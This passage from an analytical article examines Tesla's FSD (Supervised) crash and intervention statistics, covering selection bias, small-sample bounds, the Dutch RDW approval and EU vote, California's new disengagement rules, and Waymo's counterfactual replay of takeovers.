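Even when miles are matched by road class, some are harder to drive than others, and Tesla's figures do not correct for conditions such as weather and traffic. Koopman gives the example of sun glare, which by some reports makes FSD switch off. Glare makes driving harder for people too, so the driver takes over when a crash is more likely. Goodall points to a similar pattern with Autopilot, which drivers often switched off to change lanes or prepare for an exit.

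An invented example shows how strong this effect would have to be. Suppose that 30% of manual miles on each class of road are hard, and that hard miles produce five times as many crashes as easy ones. If only 3% of FSD's miles were hard, the ratio would be 0.51 even if the system made no difference to safety. Owners would have to avoid hard miles very thoroughly for that to happen. If instead 15% of FSD's miles were hard, selection alone would produce a ratio of 0.73, and the ratio due to the system itself would be about 0.70.

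Tesla's daily crash counts suggest that driving conditions matter. If crashes happened independently at a steady rate, the variance of the daily count would be about equal to its mean. For manual driving on highways, the variance was 3.7 times the mean, so crashes were bunched on particular days, and bad weather is a plausible cause. If owners prefer to drive manually in snow, manual driving would include a larger share of the miles on those days. The time of year is a smaller concern, because matching highway miles by quarter as well as by road class changes the expected number of FSD collisions by less than one.

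The cleanest solution is an experiment. Tesla could offer free months of FSD to randomly chosen owners and compare their crash rate across all driving, with the system on or off, with that of owners who received no offer. Owners' choices about where to switch the system on would not bias the comparison, and no attribution window would be needed. The effect would be diluted because owners would still do much of their driving by hand. If the offer led owners to use FSD for 30% of their miles, and FSD halved the crash rate, their total crash rate would fall by 15%. Detecting that with 80% probability would take roughly 600 major collisions in each group, or about 1.2 billion miles. By comparison, Tesla puts its American fleet's manual driving at more than 30 billion miles a year.

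### Older cars and different owners

Which cars belong in the manual group depends on the question. Tesla also compares FSD with its early cars, which have no active safety features, and reports ratios of 0.10 to 0.29. It uses those cars to represent the average American vehicle, which is more than 12 years old. Koopman objects that nearly every new car is safer than one that old. An owner deciding whether to switch FSD on already has automatic emergency braking, which also works in manual driving, so the early cars are the wrong baseline for that decision. Koopman illustrates the difference with Tesla's figures from November 2025, in which FSD went 8.9 million miles between major collisions, compared with 1.5 million for the average American vehicle and 5 million for a manually driven Tesla with active safety. Using the manually driven Tesla as the baseline instead of the average vehicle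 cuts the claimed benefit from 5.9 times to 1.8 times.

The "U.S. average" is a rough estimate. Tesla calculates it by dividing national mileage by the number of vehicles in crashes where at least one car had to be towed. As Koopman points out, a car can need towing even if no airbag deployed, so the national figure includes crashes that Tesla would not count as major for its own cars. Tesla also lacked suitable national figures for highways and other roads separately, so it split the total using the proportions from its own manually driven fleet. Tesla considers the comparison within its fleet the most valid.

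Even within the fleet, the two groups contain different mixes of cars. The FSD group contains only cars with Hardware 4, the version that Tesla wants to launch in Europe. Tesla describes no such limit for the manual group, which covers 25 billion miles and probably includes many older cars. Koopman suggests that people who pay for FSD may also be older, more careful drivers or may live in areas with better roads.

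Drivers' ages can noticeably affect crash-rate comparisons. Goodall found in survey data that nearly half of Tesla owners were between 55 and 74, compared with 27% of American licence holders, and that adjusting for age raised Tesla's reported crash rates by about 11%. That correction applies when Teslas are compared with the general public. It would cancel out of a comparison between FSD and manual driving if the same people did both, but no one has published separate age data for FSD and manual driving.

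Tesla has already built a better control group for its study of lane changes. It used only Hardware 4 cars whose owners had opted in to FSD, so the data for both modes came from the same population of vehicles. It reported ratios for minor collisions of 0.01 on highways and 0.05 elsewhere. These are far more favourable than the fleet-wide ratios of 0.41 to 0.52, and probably partly reflect which lane changes people make by hand, such as a sudden swerve into the next lane. The same control group would still be useful for the main comparison, and Tesla has the data to use it.

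### Crashes missing from the record

Tesla learns about a collision when the car transmits its data. Koopman knows of several fatal crashes in which Tesla said it received no data because the car was too badly damaged. He considers this a bias in FSD's favour. He is clearly right when FSD is compared with national figures, because police records include wrecked cars. When FSD is compared with manual driving in the same fleet, missing data biases the result only if it affects one mode more than the other. If Tesla had missed 10% of major collisions under FSD and 5% under manual driving, correcting for this would raise the matched ratio only from 0.51 to about 0.54.

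The loss could matter much more for deaths, because they are fewer and concentrated in the worst crashes. Tesla publishes no fatality rate for FSD, saying that a car's automatic report doesn't record whether someone died. Koopman replies that the company must report deaths to NHTSA and could also use data from its own insurance business.

Tesla's counts are hard to check against the NHTSA reports because very little of those reports is public. Lambert (2026), in *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*, found that Tesla had redacted the crash description in 99.9% of its reports as confidential business information. Tesla also withholds the software version and whether the car was on a road that the system was approved for. GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota redact almost none of their descriptions. Lambert is identifying some of Tesla's fatal crashes by matching the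 city, vehicle and time of the incident with local news stories.

By Lambert's count, Tesla has filed nearly 4,000 reports on its Level 2 systems, about 85% of the industry's total. This doesn't mean that Tesla's systems are more dangerous than others. Lambert believes that Tesla's drivers use them for more miles than any other maker's, and a company whose cars report crashes automatically will learn of more crashes. The order covers Level 2 crashes in which someone was hurt or killed or a vehicle was towed. Complete reports would let an outsider check whether crashes were missing from Tesla's count, but they would not provide a joint or a manual crash rate, because the order doesn't collect the miles driven or the crashes of people driving by hand.

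One outside body, the Dutch vehicle authority RDW, has looked at the data. Tesla froze the dataset in October 2025 for a months-long audit with RDW. The audit checked which mode each crash belonged to, whether any had been counted twice, and whether the counts agreed with the cars' telemetry. This makes simple counting errors less likely but doesn't address the objections about easy miles or the choice of cars.

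Koopman concludes that a fair comparison might or might not find FSD more dangerous than manual driving. Tesla's dossier is more careful than the report he was criticising, because it separates four road classes and gives an interval for each ratio. No single objection seems large enough to remove the whole difference, but together they might. If a longer window moved 100 collisions from manual driving to FSD, and FSD had half as many hard miles as manual driving, as in the example above, the ratio would rise from 0.51 to about 0.89. Newer cars or more careful owners could account for much of the remaining difference. The dossier therefore supports the claim that supervised driving has fewer crashes where owners choose to use it, but it is much weaker evidence that switching FSD on halves an owner's risk.

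### Insurance claims

Insurance records offer a check that doesn't rely on the carmaker. Insurers record a claim even if the crash destroyed the car's transmitter, and nobody has to decide whether the system was on. Koopman reports that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body, regards systems such as FSD as convenience features rather than safety features. He points out that Teslas have unimpressive records for injury and medical claims.

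These claims records are poor evidence about FSD itself. In the North American data, FSD accounted for about 7% of the combined miles driven with FSD and driven manually with active safety. Even if FSD halved the crash rate on those miles, the combined rate would fall by only 3 or 4%. That difference would be hard to detect because claims also depend on other things, including repair costs, the speed of the cars and who buys them. The records are therefore compatible with both Tesla's ratio of 0.51 and FSD having no effect. A more useful insurance study would compare claims for the same model with and without the system, and measure how much each owner used it.

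### No crashes in a million miles

Tesla could not calculate this kind of ratio for owners in Europe because they did not yet have FSD. It relied partly on its engineering fleet, for which it reported no major or minor collisions "due to FSD (Supervised) performance". Tesla gives the fleet's mileage as more than 793,000 in one part of the dossier and 993,940 in another. The calculation here uses the larger figure, which is more favourable to Tesla.

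The rule of three gives an approximate upper bound on the crash rate when no crashes have been observed. If crashes happen independently at a rate of r per million miles, the chance of having none in n million miles is e^(−rn), which falls to 5% when rn is about 3. So after n million miles with no crashes, the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 3/n per million miles. A higher rate is possible, but it would produce no crashes over that distance less than one time in 20.

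The engineering fleet drove about 1.0 million miles without a collision, so its crash rate could be as high as 3 per million miles. Manually driven Teslas with active safety features have about 1.2 major and minor collisions per million miles in Europe. The fleet's record is therefore consistent both with a system that crashes two and a half times as often as ordinary owners driving by hand and with one that hardly ever crashes. Ordinary owners driving the same distance on the same mix of roads would be expected to have about one collision, with roughly a one-in-three chance of having none. The fleet would need about 2.6 million miles without a collision to bring the upper bound down to the manual rate. For major collisions alone, it would need more than 10 million.

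The people supervising were also trained Tesla operators, not ordinary owners. In Europe, these operators drove about 1.95 million miles by hand to collect training data and had no collisions. Drivers with the average owner's collision rate would be expected to have about 2.3 collisions over that distance, with a one-in-ten chance of having none. This is weak evidence that the operators are better drivers than most, but it suggests that a clean record is not unusual for them. Goodall (2021), in *Potential Crash Rate Benchmarks for Automated Vehicles*, doubts that crash rates under trained safety drivers would carry over to the public. In California, such drivers made 159,840 unplanned takeovers between 2014 and 2018, about one every 23 miles.

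Tesla argues that its engineering operators are useful because it trains them to intervene as little as possible, so that measures such as hard braking reflect the system's own performance. That may be true of braking in ordinary driving, but the argument is much less convincing for collisions, because an operator who sees a crash coming will still try to prevent it.

A crash also might not count as "due to" FSD's performance if another driver ran into the back of the car, or if the operator took over and steered into something. The manual rate of 1.2 includes all crashes, whoever caused them, so leaving some out of the FSD count makes FSD look better by comparison. One of Tesla's tables lists zero "collisions observed" for the engineering fleet. If that is literally true, the qualification was unnecessary. Otherwise, the reader needs to know how many collisions there were and who decided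 that FSD had not caused them. Other carmakers use similar wording. Koopman cites a claim that GM's Super Cruise has had no at-fault crashes in 700 million hands-free miles, and notes that this is not the same as having no crashes.

### What Europe's first approval was based on

RDW approved FSD for use in the Netherlands on 10 April 2026, after 18 months of testing. According to RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, published after a parliamentary debate in June, it compared test vehicles using FSD in Europe with recent Teslas without FSD. It also carried out more than 1,000 test runs on tracks and public roads, and its data experts reviewed Tesla's statistics. The evidence included 1.8 million kilometres (about 1.1 million miles) driven with FSD in Europe.

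That distance is too short, by the rule of three, to show that the crash rate is lower than in manual driving. The News' *Tesla FSD Europe approval faces safety doubts* summarises a Reuters investigation in which seven traffic-safety researchers said the FSD sample was too small to compare crash rates. Tesla had instead used measures such as hard braking and use of the horn and indicators, which some of the researchers considered poor signs of crash risk.

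Tesla's own data suggest that indicator use is a poor measure of safety. In Europe, FSD signalled 24% more often per mile than manual drivers on highways and 49% more often on other roads. In North America, the difference was only 7% on highways and almost nothing on other roads, yet FSD's collision rates were about half those of manual drivers, so more signalling does not explain the lower rates. Hard braking is a more plausible measure because it often comes just before a crash. But a supervisor who brakes early can prevent automatic hard braking, so this measure also reflects the driver and the machine together.

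Tesla also compared FSD in North America with manual driving in Europe, which is a harder test because European roads have lower crash rates. FSD's major collision rate was 43% lower than the European manual rate on main through roads and 16% lower on urban collectors. On highways the rates were almost identical, at 0.118 for FSD and 0.117 for manual driving, and on local roads the difference was small enough to be due to chance. According to one passage in the dossier, FSD did better on every point estimate, but its highway rate was slightly higher. A more basic flaw is that the two groups differ in continent as well as in mode of driving. RDW has also stated that the American and European versions of FSD use different software and are "NOT comparable".

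RDW, the approval authority, later weakened its safety claim. When it announced the approval, it called FSD "safer than other driver assistance systems". In its explanation after the debate, it called FSD "at least as safe as" them. Both times, it gave continuous, strict monitoring of the driver as the reason. RDW was therefore comparing the safety of one supervised system with that of others. It did not claim to have shown that supervised driving has a lower crash rate than manual driving.

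RDW stated that using Tesla's FSD Supervised correctly makes a "positive contribution" to road safety. The European Transport Safety Council's letter of 16 April, *Questions on RDW's Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026), specifically questioned this statement. The word "correctly" matters because a crash rate covers everyone who uses the system, including people who use it badly.

### The first Dutch results

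Approval allowed Tesla to collect its first European figures from ordinary owners. Vasquez's *Tesla Published Its First European FSD Safety Report* gives the results from 10 April to 5 June 2026.

| Road | FSD collisions | FSD km (millions) | Manual collisions | Manual km (millions) | Expected at the manual rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 0 | 16.6 | 33 | 158.7 | 3.5 |
| Other roads | 3 | 7.0 | 109 | 152.9 | 5.0 |
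| Total | 3 | 23.6 | 142 | 311.6 | 8.4 |

Tesla's headline claim was that FSD had 3.5 times fewer collisions. As in North America, owners used FSD more on highways, which made up 70% of the distance driven with FSD and 51% of the distance driven manually. FSD had three collisions, compared with 8.4 expected from manual driving with the same share of highway distance, a ratio of about 0.36. With only three collisions, the 95% interval for the ratio runs from 0.07 to 1.04, so the result is encouraging but doesn't quite rule out no difference.

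The evidence is stronger for highways. With no collisions in 16.6 million kilometres, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.18 per million, slightly below the manual rate of 0.21. On other roads, the ratio of the FSD collision rate to the manual rate is 0.60, with an interval from 0.12 to 1.8. If the true ratio were 0.60, distinguishing it reliably from 1 would take about 30 FSD collisions. At the rate so far, that would require about 70 million kilometres of FSD driving on non-highway roads, ten times what owners drove in those eight weeks.

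Vasquez considers the comparison within Tesla's fleet sound, but notes that the manual group is all Tesla drivers in the Netherlands, while the first people to use FSD may be unusually attentive. Early users might also deliberately test the system in difficult places, which would raise their crash rate. The figures don't include severity, so the three collisions could have been minor or serious.

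RDW reported that, over much the same period, nearly 40,000 Teslas had driven about 24 million kilometres with FSD "without any relevant incidents". Tesla had counted three collisions over almost the same distance. Both statements can be true if RDW did not consider those collisions relevant, but its explanation doesn't define the word. As with "due to", outsiders can't see which incidents were excluded from the count. For now, RDW requires Tesla to report monthly instead of annually, which should produce enough data to narrow the intervals if the reports include every collision.

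### The vote on EU-wide approval

Other EU countries can recognise the Dutch approval individually. Cook's *Tesla's driver-assist system wins provisional approval ahead of EU-wide vote* reports that Italy became the 12th European country to permit the system. EU-wide approval requires a vote by a committee of member states. ETSC's *Q&A* (2026), published on 1 December, gives 15 December as a possible date for the vote.

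Approval needs at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. TechCentral.ie's *Tesla’s Christmas wish* reports that Germany has said it will support approval, while France won't authorise the system as it stands. Sweden's transport administration objected to a setting that lets drivers tell the car to exceed the speed limit. The Danish road authority says that if the committee rejects the request, the Dutch approval would lapse after six months, along with the national approvals based on it.

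Tesla's system is now called Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe, after German objections to the old name. On 3 November, RDW confirmed that Tesla had also reduced the amount by which drivers can set the car to exceed the speed limit, from a maximum of 50% to 10% (Afonso, 2026, *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*). Lower speeds should make crashes less frequent and less severe, so the earlier Dutch results may understate the safety of the current version. Analysts should still report the miles before and after the change separately, because a pooled crash rate would mix two versions, only one of which is still on sale.

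## Counting and sorting the driver's interventions

A crash count leaves out the errors that supervisors corrected, such as the left-turn near-miss described earlier. An intervention log can include them.

In the model fleet from earlier, supervisors caught 18 errors that would have ended in a crash and missed two over 10 million miles. An analyst who could find those 18 in the log could directly calculate the machine's error rate, (18 + 2) / 10 = 2 per million miles, and the supervisors' catch rate, 18 out of 20. But the log might also hold tens of thousands of other interventions, most of which prevented nothing.

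### Five reasons for taking over

| Class | Example | Bearing on the machine-alone crash rate |
|---|---|---|
| Needed to avoid a crash | The car pulls out in front of oncoming traffic and the driver brakes. | Direct. The machine would probably have crashed. |
| Needed to obey the law | On an empty street, the car is about to roll through a stop sign. | Partial. Nothing would have happened this time, but the same error in traffic could cause a crash. |
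| Precautionary | Children are standing at the kerb. The car has begun to slow, but the driver brakes in case it doesn't slow enough. | Usually small, but uncertain. |
| Comfort or route | The car takes a bend more slowly than the driver likes, or heads for the wrong exit. | Almost none. |
| Started by the machine | Low sun blinds a camera and the system hands back control. | Depends on whether the car could have stopped safely by itself. |

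Interventions for comfort may well be the largest class. Schwager, Anastasio and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, separate mandatory interventions, which the system's design demands, from voluntary ones. They describe an earlier road study in which drivers noted why they intervened during everyday trips. Most were adjusting the car to their own taste, for example by changing its speed in curves. One driver pressed the accelerator four times while the car slowed for two lower speed limits, and said that a later, smoother deceleration would have been better. The system in that study controlled only speed, so the mix of reasons could differ in a car that also steers and chooses lanes.

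Those four presses also show why an analyst needs to know what a log records. In that system the brake switches the automation off, but the accelerator only overrides it until the driver lets go, so a log of disengagements would omit all four. It would also omit more serious cases, such as a driver accelerating to clear a junction after the car stalls halfway across.

Disengagements started by the machine can themselves be dangerous. In October 2021 a test car from the developer Pony.ai hit a centre divider and a traffic sign. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) reports the federal finding that the automated system had shut down less than 2.5 seconds earlier. A diagnostic check could wrongly flag a trivial rounding discrepancy as an error in the car's location. If a supervisor at the wheel had reacted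 quickly enough, the same fault might only have been logged as a disengagement.

### Where reviewers disagree

The hardest distinction to draw is between necessary and precautionary interventions. One reviewer of the left-turn near-miss might say the car still had a metre and a half to spare and could have stopped by itself. Another might reply that the car had just misjudged a gap, so reviewers shouldn't assume it would have corrected the error. The video is consistent with both views because it doesn't show what the car would have done if the driver hadn't braked.

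Reviewers can label what is visible very consistently. Xiang, Zhang and Yan (2025), in *Exploring Micro Accidents and Driver Responses in Automated Driving*, report an average kappa of 0.95 for the labels two researchers gave to 50 clips. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect. The labels covered things like the weather, the type of road and whether the car was off-centre in its lane. Reviewers shouldn't be expected to agree as closely on whether a car would have crashed if the driver hadn't intervened. Asking the driver helps only a little, since drivers know why they braked but not what would have happened otherwise.

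Reviewers who can't agree on a yes or no can give each intervention a probability of ending in a crash and add the probabilities up. Here is an invented log for the model fleet's 10 million miles:

| Class | Interventions | Chance that each would have ended in a crash | Expected crashes prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apparent emergencies | 20 | 0.6 | 12 |
| Needed to obey the law | 500 | 0.01 | 5 |
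| Precautionary | 10,000 | 0.0001 | 1 |
| Total | | | 18 |

If 1 in 1,000 precautionary interventions prevented a crash, instead of 1 in 10,000, they would account for ten crashes instead of one, and the estimated machine-alone crash rate would rise from 2.0 to 2.9 per million miles. Reviewers can't tell those two probabilities apart by watching videos, so analysts simulate the seconds after a takeover. For the same reason, analysts can't safely discard precautionary interventions just because each one looks harmless.

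### Tesla's fixed-route tests

Tesla has published one large set of sorted disengagements. From June to November 2025, its trained drivers repeatedly drove fixed routes in Amsterdam, Barcelona, Copenhagen, Munich, Paris and Rome. Tesla chose routes with many roundabouts, cyclists, trams and busy junctions, and says it had not trained the system on those routes. Each traffic light, crosswalk or other listed feature counts as a test. The car fails if the driver disengages because this seems necessary to keep the drive safe or legal, so in principle takeovers for comfort don't count as failures.

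The tests in the results table total 233,021, of which 2,267 (0.97%) failed. Tesla reports no safety-critical events. It also gives each route's length and number of runs (Amsterdam's is 56.8 km, and drivers completed it 99 times). Across the six cities, drivers completed 611 runs and covered about 22,900 km, so one test failed every 10 km, or roughly every 19 minutes of driving. The 99% pass rate looks better than a failure every 10 km, though both describe the same result, because an average run contains about 380 tests.

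Many of those tests may have been easy. One set of results from rainy weather lists 1,808 intersections, 704 crosswalks and 112 places to yield to trams. Every number in that set is a multiple of 16, as you would expect if drivers completed one route 16 times and Tesla counted every feature on the map each time. A tram is unlikely to have been at all seven tram crossings on every run, so if Tesla counted this way, the car passed some of the tests by driving through an empty crossing.

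The number of disengagements is also hard to work out from the number of failures. A single junction may have a traffic light, a crosswalk and a cycle lane, so one disengagement there could count as three failures. If every disengagement counted as three, there were only about 760 disengagements, or one every 30 km. But Tesla counts only disengagements within the predefined scenarios, so the table omits takeovers on the road between scenarios.

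Failures also cluster. Traffic lights account for 846 of them, or 37%. In one city's daytime runs, the car failed 58 of 291 bus-lane tests, which suggests that it kept making the same mistake in the same places. Tesla's confidence intervals are based on the assumption that the tests are independent, so they are probably too narrow. Finding a repeated mistake at a known place is still useful to engineers.

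| Figure | Driver and machine together | Machine alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0.97% of tests failed | Little, because the driver took over each time | In the driver's judgement, it could not handle about one test in 100 safely and legally |
| One failed test per 10 km | How often a trained driver had to step in on difficult city routes | On average it would have failed nearly four tests per run |
| No safety-critical events | The pair covered 22,900 km without one | Tesla judged none of the failures to be that serious |

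Most of the failures need not have led to a crash. A car in a bus lane, for example, is usually breaking a rule without being about to hit anything. But the machine would be worse than a human driver if even a tiny fraction of its failures were dangerous. On urban collectors in Europe, manually driven Teslas with active safety features have about 1.6 major and minor collisions per million miles. At that rate, 22,900 km (14,200 miles) would produce 0.023 collisions. For the machine alone to do as well, no more than about one failure in 100,000 could lead to a collision. If one in 1,000 did, the machine alone would have about 160 collisions per million miles, a hundred times the manual rate.

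Tesla chose these routes for their difficulty, so people would probably crash more than usual on them too, which would narrow the gap somewhat. Even if Tesla is right that none of the 2,267 failures was dangerous, the upper bound on the machine-alone rate, by the rule of three, would still be about 210 per million miles. The tests give a good list of what the system still does badly in European cities, but they are far too small to show how often it would crash.

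### Telling drivers to intervene as little as possible

Tesla trains its European engineering drivers to intervene as little as possible. It says that safety metrics collected from their fleet therefore show the system's "true performance".

Drivers who follow the instruction put up with slow bends and odd lane choices, and they hold back from many precautionary takeovers. Waiting lets them see how the car passes a parked van, which an owner who brakes for every van never learns. A hundred disengagements by these drivers are more worrying than a hundred by owners, because these drivers were told to avoid them. If Tesla gave its fixed-route drivers the same training, the 2,267 failures exclude everything those drivers felt they could tolerate.

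The drivers still step in to prevent a crash, so the fleet's data can show how the machine drives up to the point of danger but not what it would do after that. Waiting longer before stepping in gives cleaner data, but it also leaves the driver less time to recover, so drivers may catch fewer of the machine's errors in time.

Tesla's engineering fleet sounded the horn 80 to 87% less often per mile than European owners driving by hand, and Tesla includes this among the measures that show true performance. But as Tesla also notes, only the driver can sound the horn, and drivers trained to do as little as possible will honk less however well or badly the car drives.

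Automatic emergency braking offers a better test of whether owners hide the machine's errors by braking early. If they do, a fleet whose drivers wait longer to intervene should trigger emergency braking more often. On local roads in Europe, the engineering fleet had 683 activations per million miles, slightly more than owners driving by hand (654). American owners using FSD on local roads had 56, about a sixth of the American rate for manual driving. This is consistent with owners braking before the emergency system has to.

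The evidence is thin, though. The European figure is based on 37 activations in 54,000 miles, clustered on particular days, and Tesla points out that the software changed during the period. On highways and main through roads, the engineering fleet had fewer activations per mile than the American owners, and early braking by owners can't explain that difference.

### Why disengagements per mile mislead

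The number of disengagements per mile is hard to interpret because it depends on where the system is driven. Suppose a system needs a takeover every 10 miles in the city and every 1,000 miles on the highway. A company that splits its test miles equally between them will report about one disengagement every 20 miles. If the company moves to 90% highway driving without changing the software, it will report about one every 92 miles.

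The disengagement rate depends just as much on the driver. Suppose a 2,000-mile trip has 100 doubtful moments, one of which would end in a crash if the driver didn't intervene. A cautious driver who takes over every time averages one disengagement every 20 miles, while a more tolerant driver who takes over only for the worst five averages one every 400 miles. If the dangerous moment is among those five, both drivers prevent the same crash, and the machine is equally bad in both cases.

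A company can reduce interventions without making the car safer. Schwager and colleagues used a simulator and 43 participants to test a speed-control system that learned from drivers' corrections. Participants intervened significantly less often because the car had learned how fast they liked to go, and they were more satisfied. But the simulated drives contained no situations outside the system's design limits, and the researchers treated every intervention as a matter of preference.

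Comparing rates across studies can produce absurd results. By Goodall's count, test drivers in California took over once every 23 miles from 2014 to 2018. Tesla's 2025 system failed a test about every six miles on the company's fixed routes. Taken at face value, these rates would make Tesla's system nearly four times worse than the much older test cars. The difference is more likely due to Tesla packing its routes with difficult junctions and scoring each feature separately.

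Once investors or regulators pay attention to the intervention rate, companies have a reason to keep it low. They can choose easier roads or classify more takeovers as routine, which only makes the statistics misleading. They can also encourage drivers to wait longer before taking over, which puts other road users at risk.

### California stops collecting disengagement reports

California had the best-known public record of disengagements. From 2014, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) required companies testing automated vehicles to report disengagements every year. The last full year of reports, which ended in November 2025, covered more than 9 million test miles, according to the DMV. The requirement did not apply to cars operating under a deployment permit, which companies need for commercial service, or to privately owned Level 2 cars.

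The California Code of Regulations formerly defined a disengagement as a deactivation that occurred when the technology failed or when safe operation required the test driver to take immediate manual control, which leaves out takeovers for comfort. But California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, which explains the department's new rules, describes the old definition as covering any deactivation, "including precautionary or routine interventions". Some companies may also have read the rule this broadly, while others followed the narrower text. A cautious company that reported everything would then have looked worse than a competitor that reported only emergencies.

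New regulations, approved on 28 April 2026, abolished the reports. The DMV's reason was that they "did not provide meaningful safety insights". Some of the new provisions are taking effect in stages, as California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) explains. In place of disengagements, the California State Assembly lists these reports:

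- takeovers by a test driver in response to a system failure, meaning a malfunction that stops the system from reliably doing its part of the driving on a sustained basis;
- immobilizations, when a driverless car stops in a traffic lane and a person has to retrieve or drive it;
- hard braking by test vehicles in autonomous mode, on roads with limits of 35 mph or more, if the car slows by at least 3 metres per second and decelerates at more than 5 metres per second squared for half a second;
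- total miles travelled.

Suppose a test car in California had made the mistake in the left-turn near-miss. Under the old rule, the company would have had to report it, because safe operation required the driver to take over. The new rule might not require a report, because the system was working normally and misjudged a single gap, which doesn't clearly amount to a malfunction. The incident also wouldn't count as hard braking, because the driver's foot switched the system off and the car was moving at only about 2 metres per second.

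The DMV has a fair case against the old reports, which mixed serious errors with routine caution and drew complaints from "stakeholders" about burdensome overreporting. The new measures will pick up problems that disengagement counts handled badly, such as cars that brake sharply for no good reason. Rear-end collisions made up 58% of the automated-vehicle crashes reported to the DMV from 2018 to 2022, according to research cited by the State Assembly. But the state may now receive fewer reports of takeovers needed to avoid a crash, and those matter most for the machine-alone rate. Requiring companies to report those takeovers separately, with a short recording of each, would have cut the excess reports and kept the useful ones.

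### Owners' logs and Tesla's missing figures

For systems already on sale, some owners keep their own records of trips and takeovers. These reflect ordinary supervision, which an engineering fleet can't provide. Their weakness is that owners choose which trips to record. If owners make 1,000 ten-mile trips and 20 of them include one serious takeover each, the true rate is one every 500 miles. But if they log all 20 of those trips and only a quarter of the uneventful ones, the logged rate will be about one every 130 miles. Enthusiasts who leave out embarrassing trips would make takeovers look rarer than they are. Owners also decide for themselves what counts as serious, and some seek out difficult junctions to test a new software version.

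Videos are more selective still. Xiang and colleagues searched video sites for words such as "takeover", "emergency", "crash" and "fail", and excluded many clips of normal driving. Of the 277 clips they kept, 43% showed risky lane changes or wrong turns and only 7% showed traffic violations such as running a red light. In Tesla's fixed-route tests, by contrast, traffic lights were the largest source of failures. Neither the clips nor the tests show the true mix of errors on ordinary roads, and the clips have no mileage from which to calculate a rate. The demonstration videos in Tesla's dossier were selected the opposite way, since they all show drives with no interventions.

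Tesla could answer much of this question with its own data, because its cars record how they are driven. In its dossier, Tesla says that disengagement rates among its customers have fallen, and treats this as evidence that the system is becoming safer. It refers the reader to another of its studies for the figures, but that study is about driver fatigue and contains no disengagement rates.

The argument has some merit. A falling disengagement rate alone could mean a better machine or less attentive drivers. But less attentive drivers would miss more errors, so crashes should go up. If the errors drivers catch and the errors they miss both become rarer, the machine must be making fewer errors. The collision rates discussed earlier fell on most types of road between 2024 and 2025, though not always by a statistically significant amount.

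The argument depends on a count of the interventions needed to avoid a crash. Total disengagements could fall because the car now takes bends at a speed people like, while that count stays the same. To rule that out, Tesla would have to publish customer interventions by class, type of road and software version, with the miles driven for each. Anyone assessing another carmaker's Level 2 system would need the same breakdown.

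## Estimating what would have happened without the intervention

To find out which takeovers prevented a crash, an analyst can return to the moment when the supervisor stepped in and let the machine keep driving in a simulation. This is counterfactual replay. At Waymo, Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020), in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, applied it to a year of supervised driving around Phoenix, Arizona. Their procedure has six steps:

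1. Take the car's log up to the takeover, with its position, speed and acceleration, and the sensor recordings.
2. Start the driving software from that state and let it continue for a few seconds as if nobody had intervened.
3. Compare the simulated path with the paths that other road users really took. If the car never overlaps with anyone, count no contact.
4. If it does overlap, replace the other road user's recorded movements with a model of how a person would have responded.
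5. If contact still follows, estimate its severity from what the car hit, the speed and the angle.
6. Add the simulated contacts to the real ones.

Step 4 is necessary because other road users reacted to what the supervisor did, not to what the machine would have done. Schwall and colleagues give the example of a car that slows for a pedestrian near a crosswalk. The safety driver sees that the pedestrian isn't going to cross and speeds up, so the driver behind never has to brake. If the simulated car slows down while the car behind keeps its recorded speed, the two will overlap in the simulation, although a real driver would probably have braked.

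The left-turn near-miss described earlier shows how much depends on this step. Suppose the machine would have continued the turn. The oncoming driver notices half a second after the turning car starts to move, and can brake at 7 metres per second squared, which is hard braking on a dry road. If the oncoming driver then takes one second to react, their car stops about a metre short, but if they take a second and a half, it hits the turning car at about 25 mph.

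### From Google's 13 contacts to Waymo's 47

Google's self-driving car project, which later became Waymo, used an earlier form of replay in its 2015 disengagement report to California. The report covered about 424,000 miles and 341 disengagements. In 69 of them, the test driver took over for safety. In Google's simulations, 13 of those 69 would have ended in contact with another object without the takeover, or about 31 per million miles.

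Schwall and colleagues cover far more driving, with 6.1 million miles under a trained safety driver in 2019 and 65,000 driverless miles up to September 2020. The cars had 20 real contacts, and another 27 contacts occurred in simulations of what would have happened if the safety driver had not taken over. In two of the real contacts, the safety driver had already taken over, and the collision was moderately worse when simulated without the takeover. Waymo counts those two as simulated, so its published totals are 18 actual and 29 simulated contacts.

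| Severity | Actual | Simulated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| S0: no injury expected | 14 | 16 | 30 |
| S1: at least a 10% chance of a minor injury or worse, no airbag | 1 | 8 | 9 |
| S1: as above, with an airbag firing in any vehicle | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| S2 and S3: more serious injuries | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 18 | 29 | 47 |

These totals include every touch, even a pedestrian walking into the side of a stationary car, so they can't be compared with police-reported crashes. The simulated contacts were more serious on average. They make up 13 of the 17 contacts at level S1, so an ordinary crash record would have missed most of the contacts at that level. Schwall and colleagues acknowledge that the absence of S2 and S3 events is weak evidence. By the rule of three, 6.1 million miles without such an event is compatible with a rate of one every two million miles.

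The two columns also contain different kinds of collision. Fourteen of the 16 rear-end collisions actually happened, while 14 of the 15 angled collisions, which are typical of junctions, were simulated. A safety driver can do little about a car coming up from behind, but can brake for one that pulls across in front.

Waymo judged that another road user had broken a rule or made some other error in nearly all 47 events, including all eight at the airbag level. One of those drivers was going the wrong way at night, and another ran a red light. The software's actions contributed more in a few simulations. In four, it turned right across a vehicle that was passing on the right, and in two it moved sideways in front of a vehicle in the next lane.

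For the machine-alone crash rate, fault matters less than the 27 events in which a person in the driver's seat avoided a contact that the software did not avoid in simulation. Schwall and colleagues warn against treating these people as typical drivers, because Waymo chose them for their good records and trained them in defensive driving.

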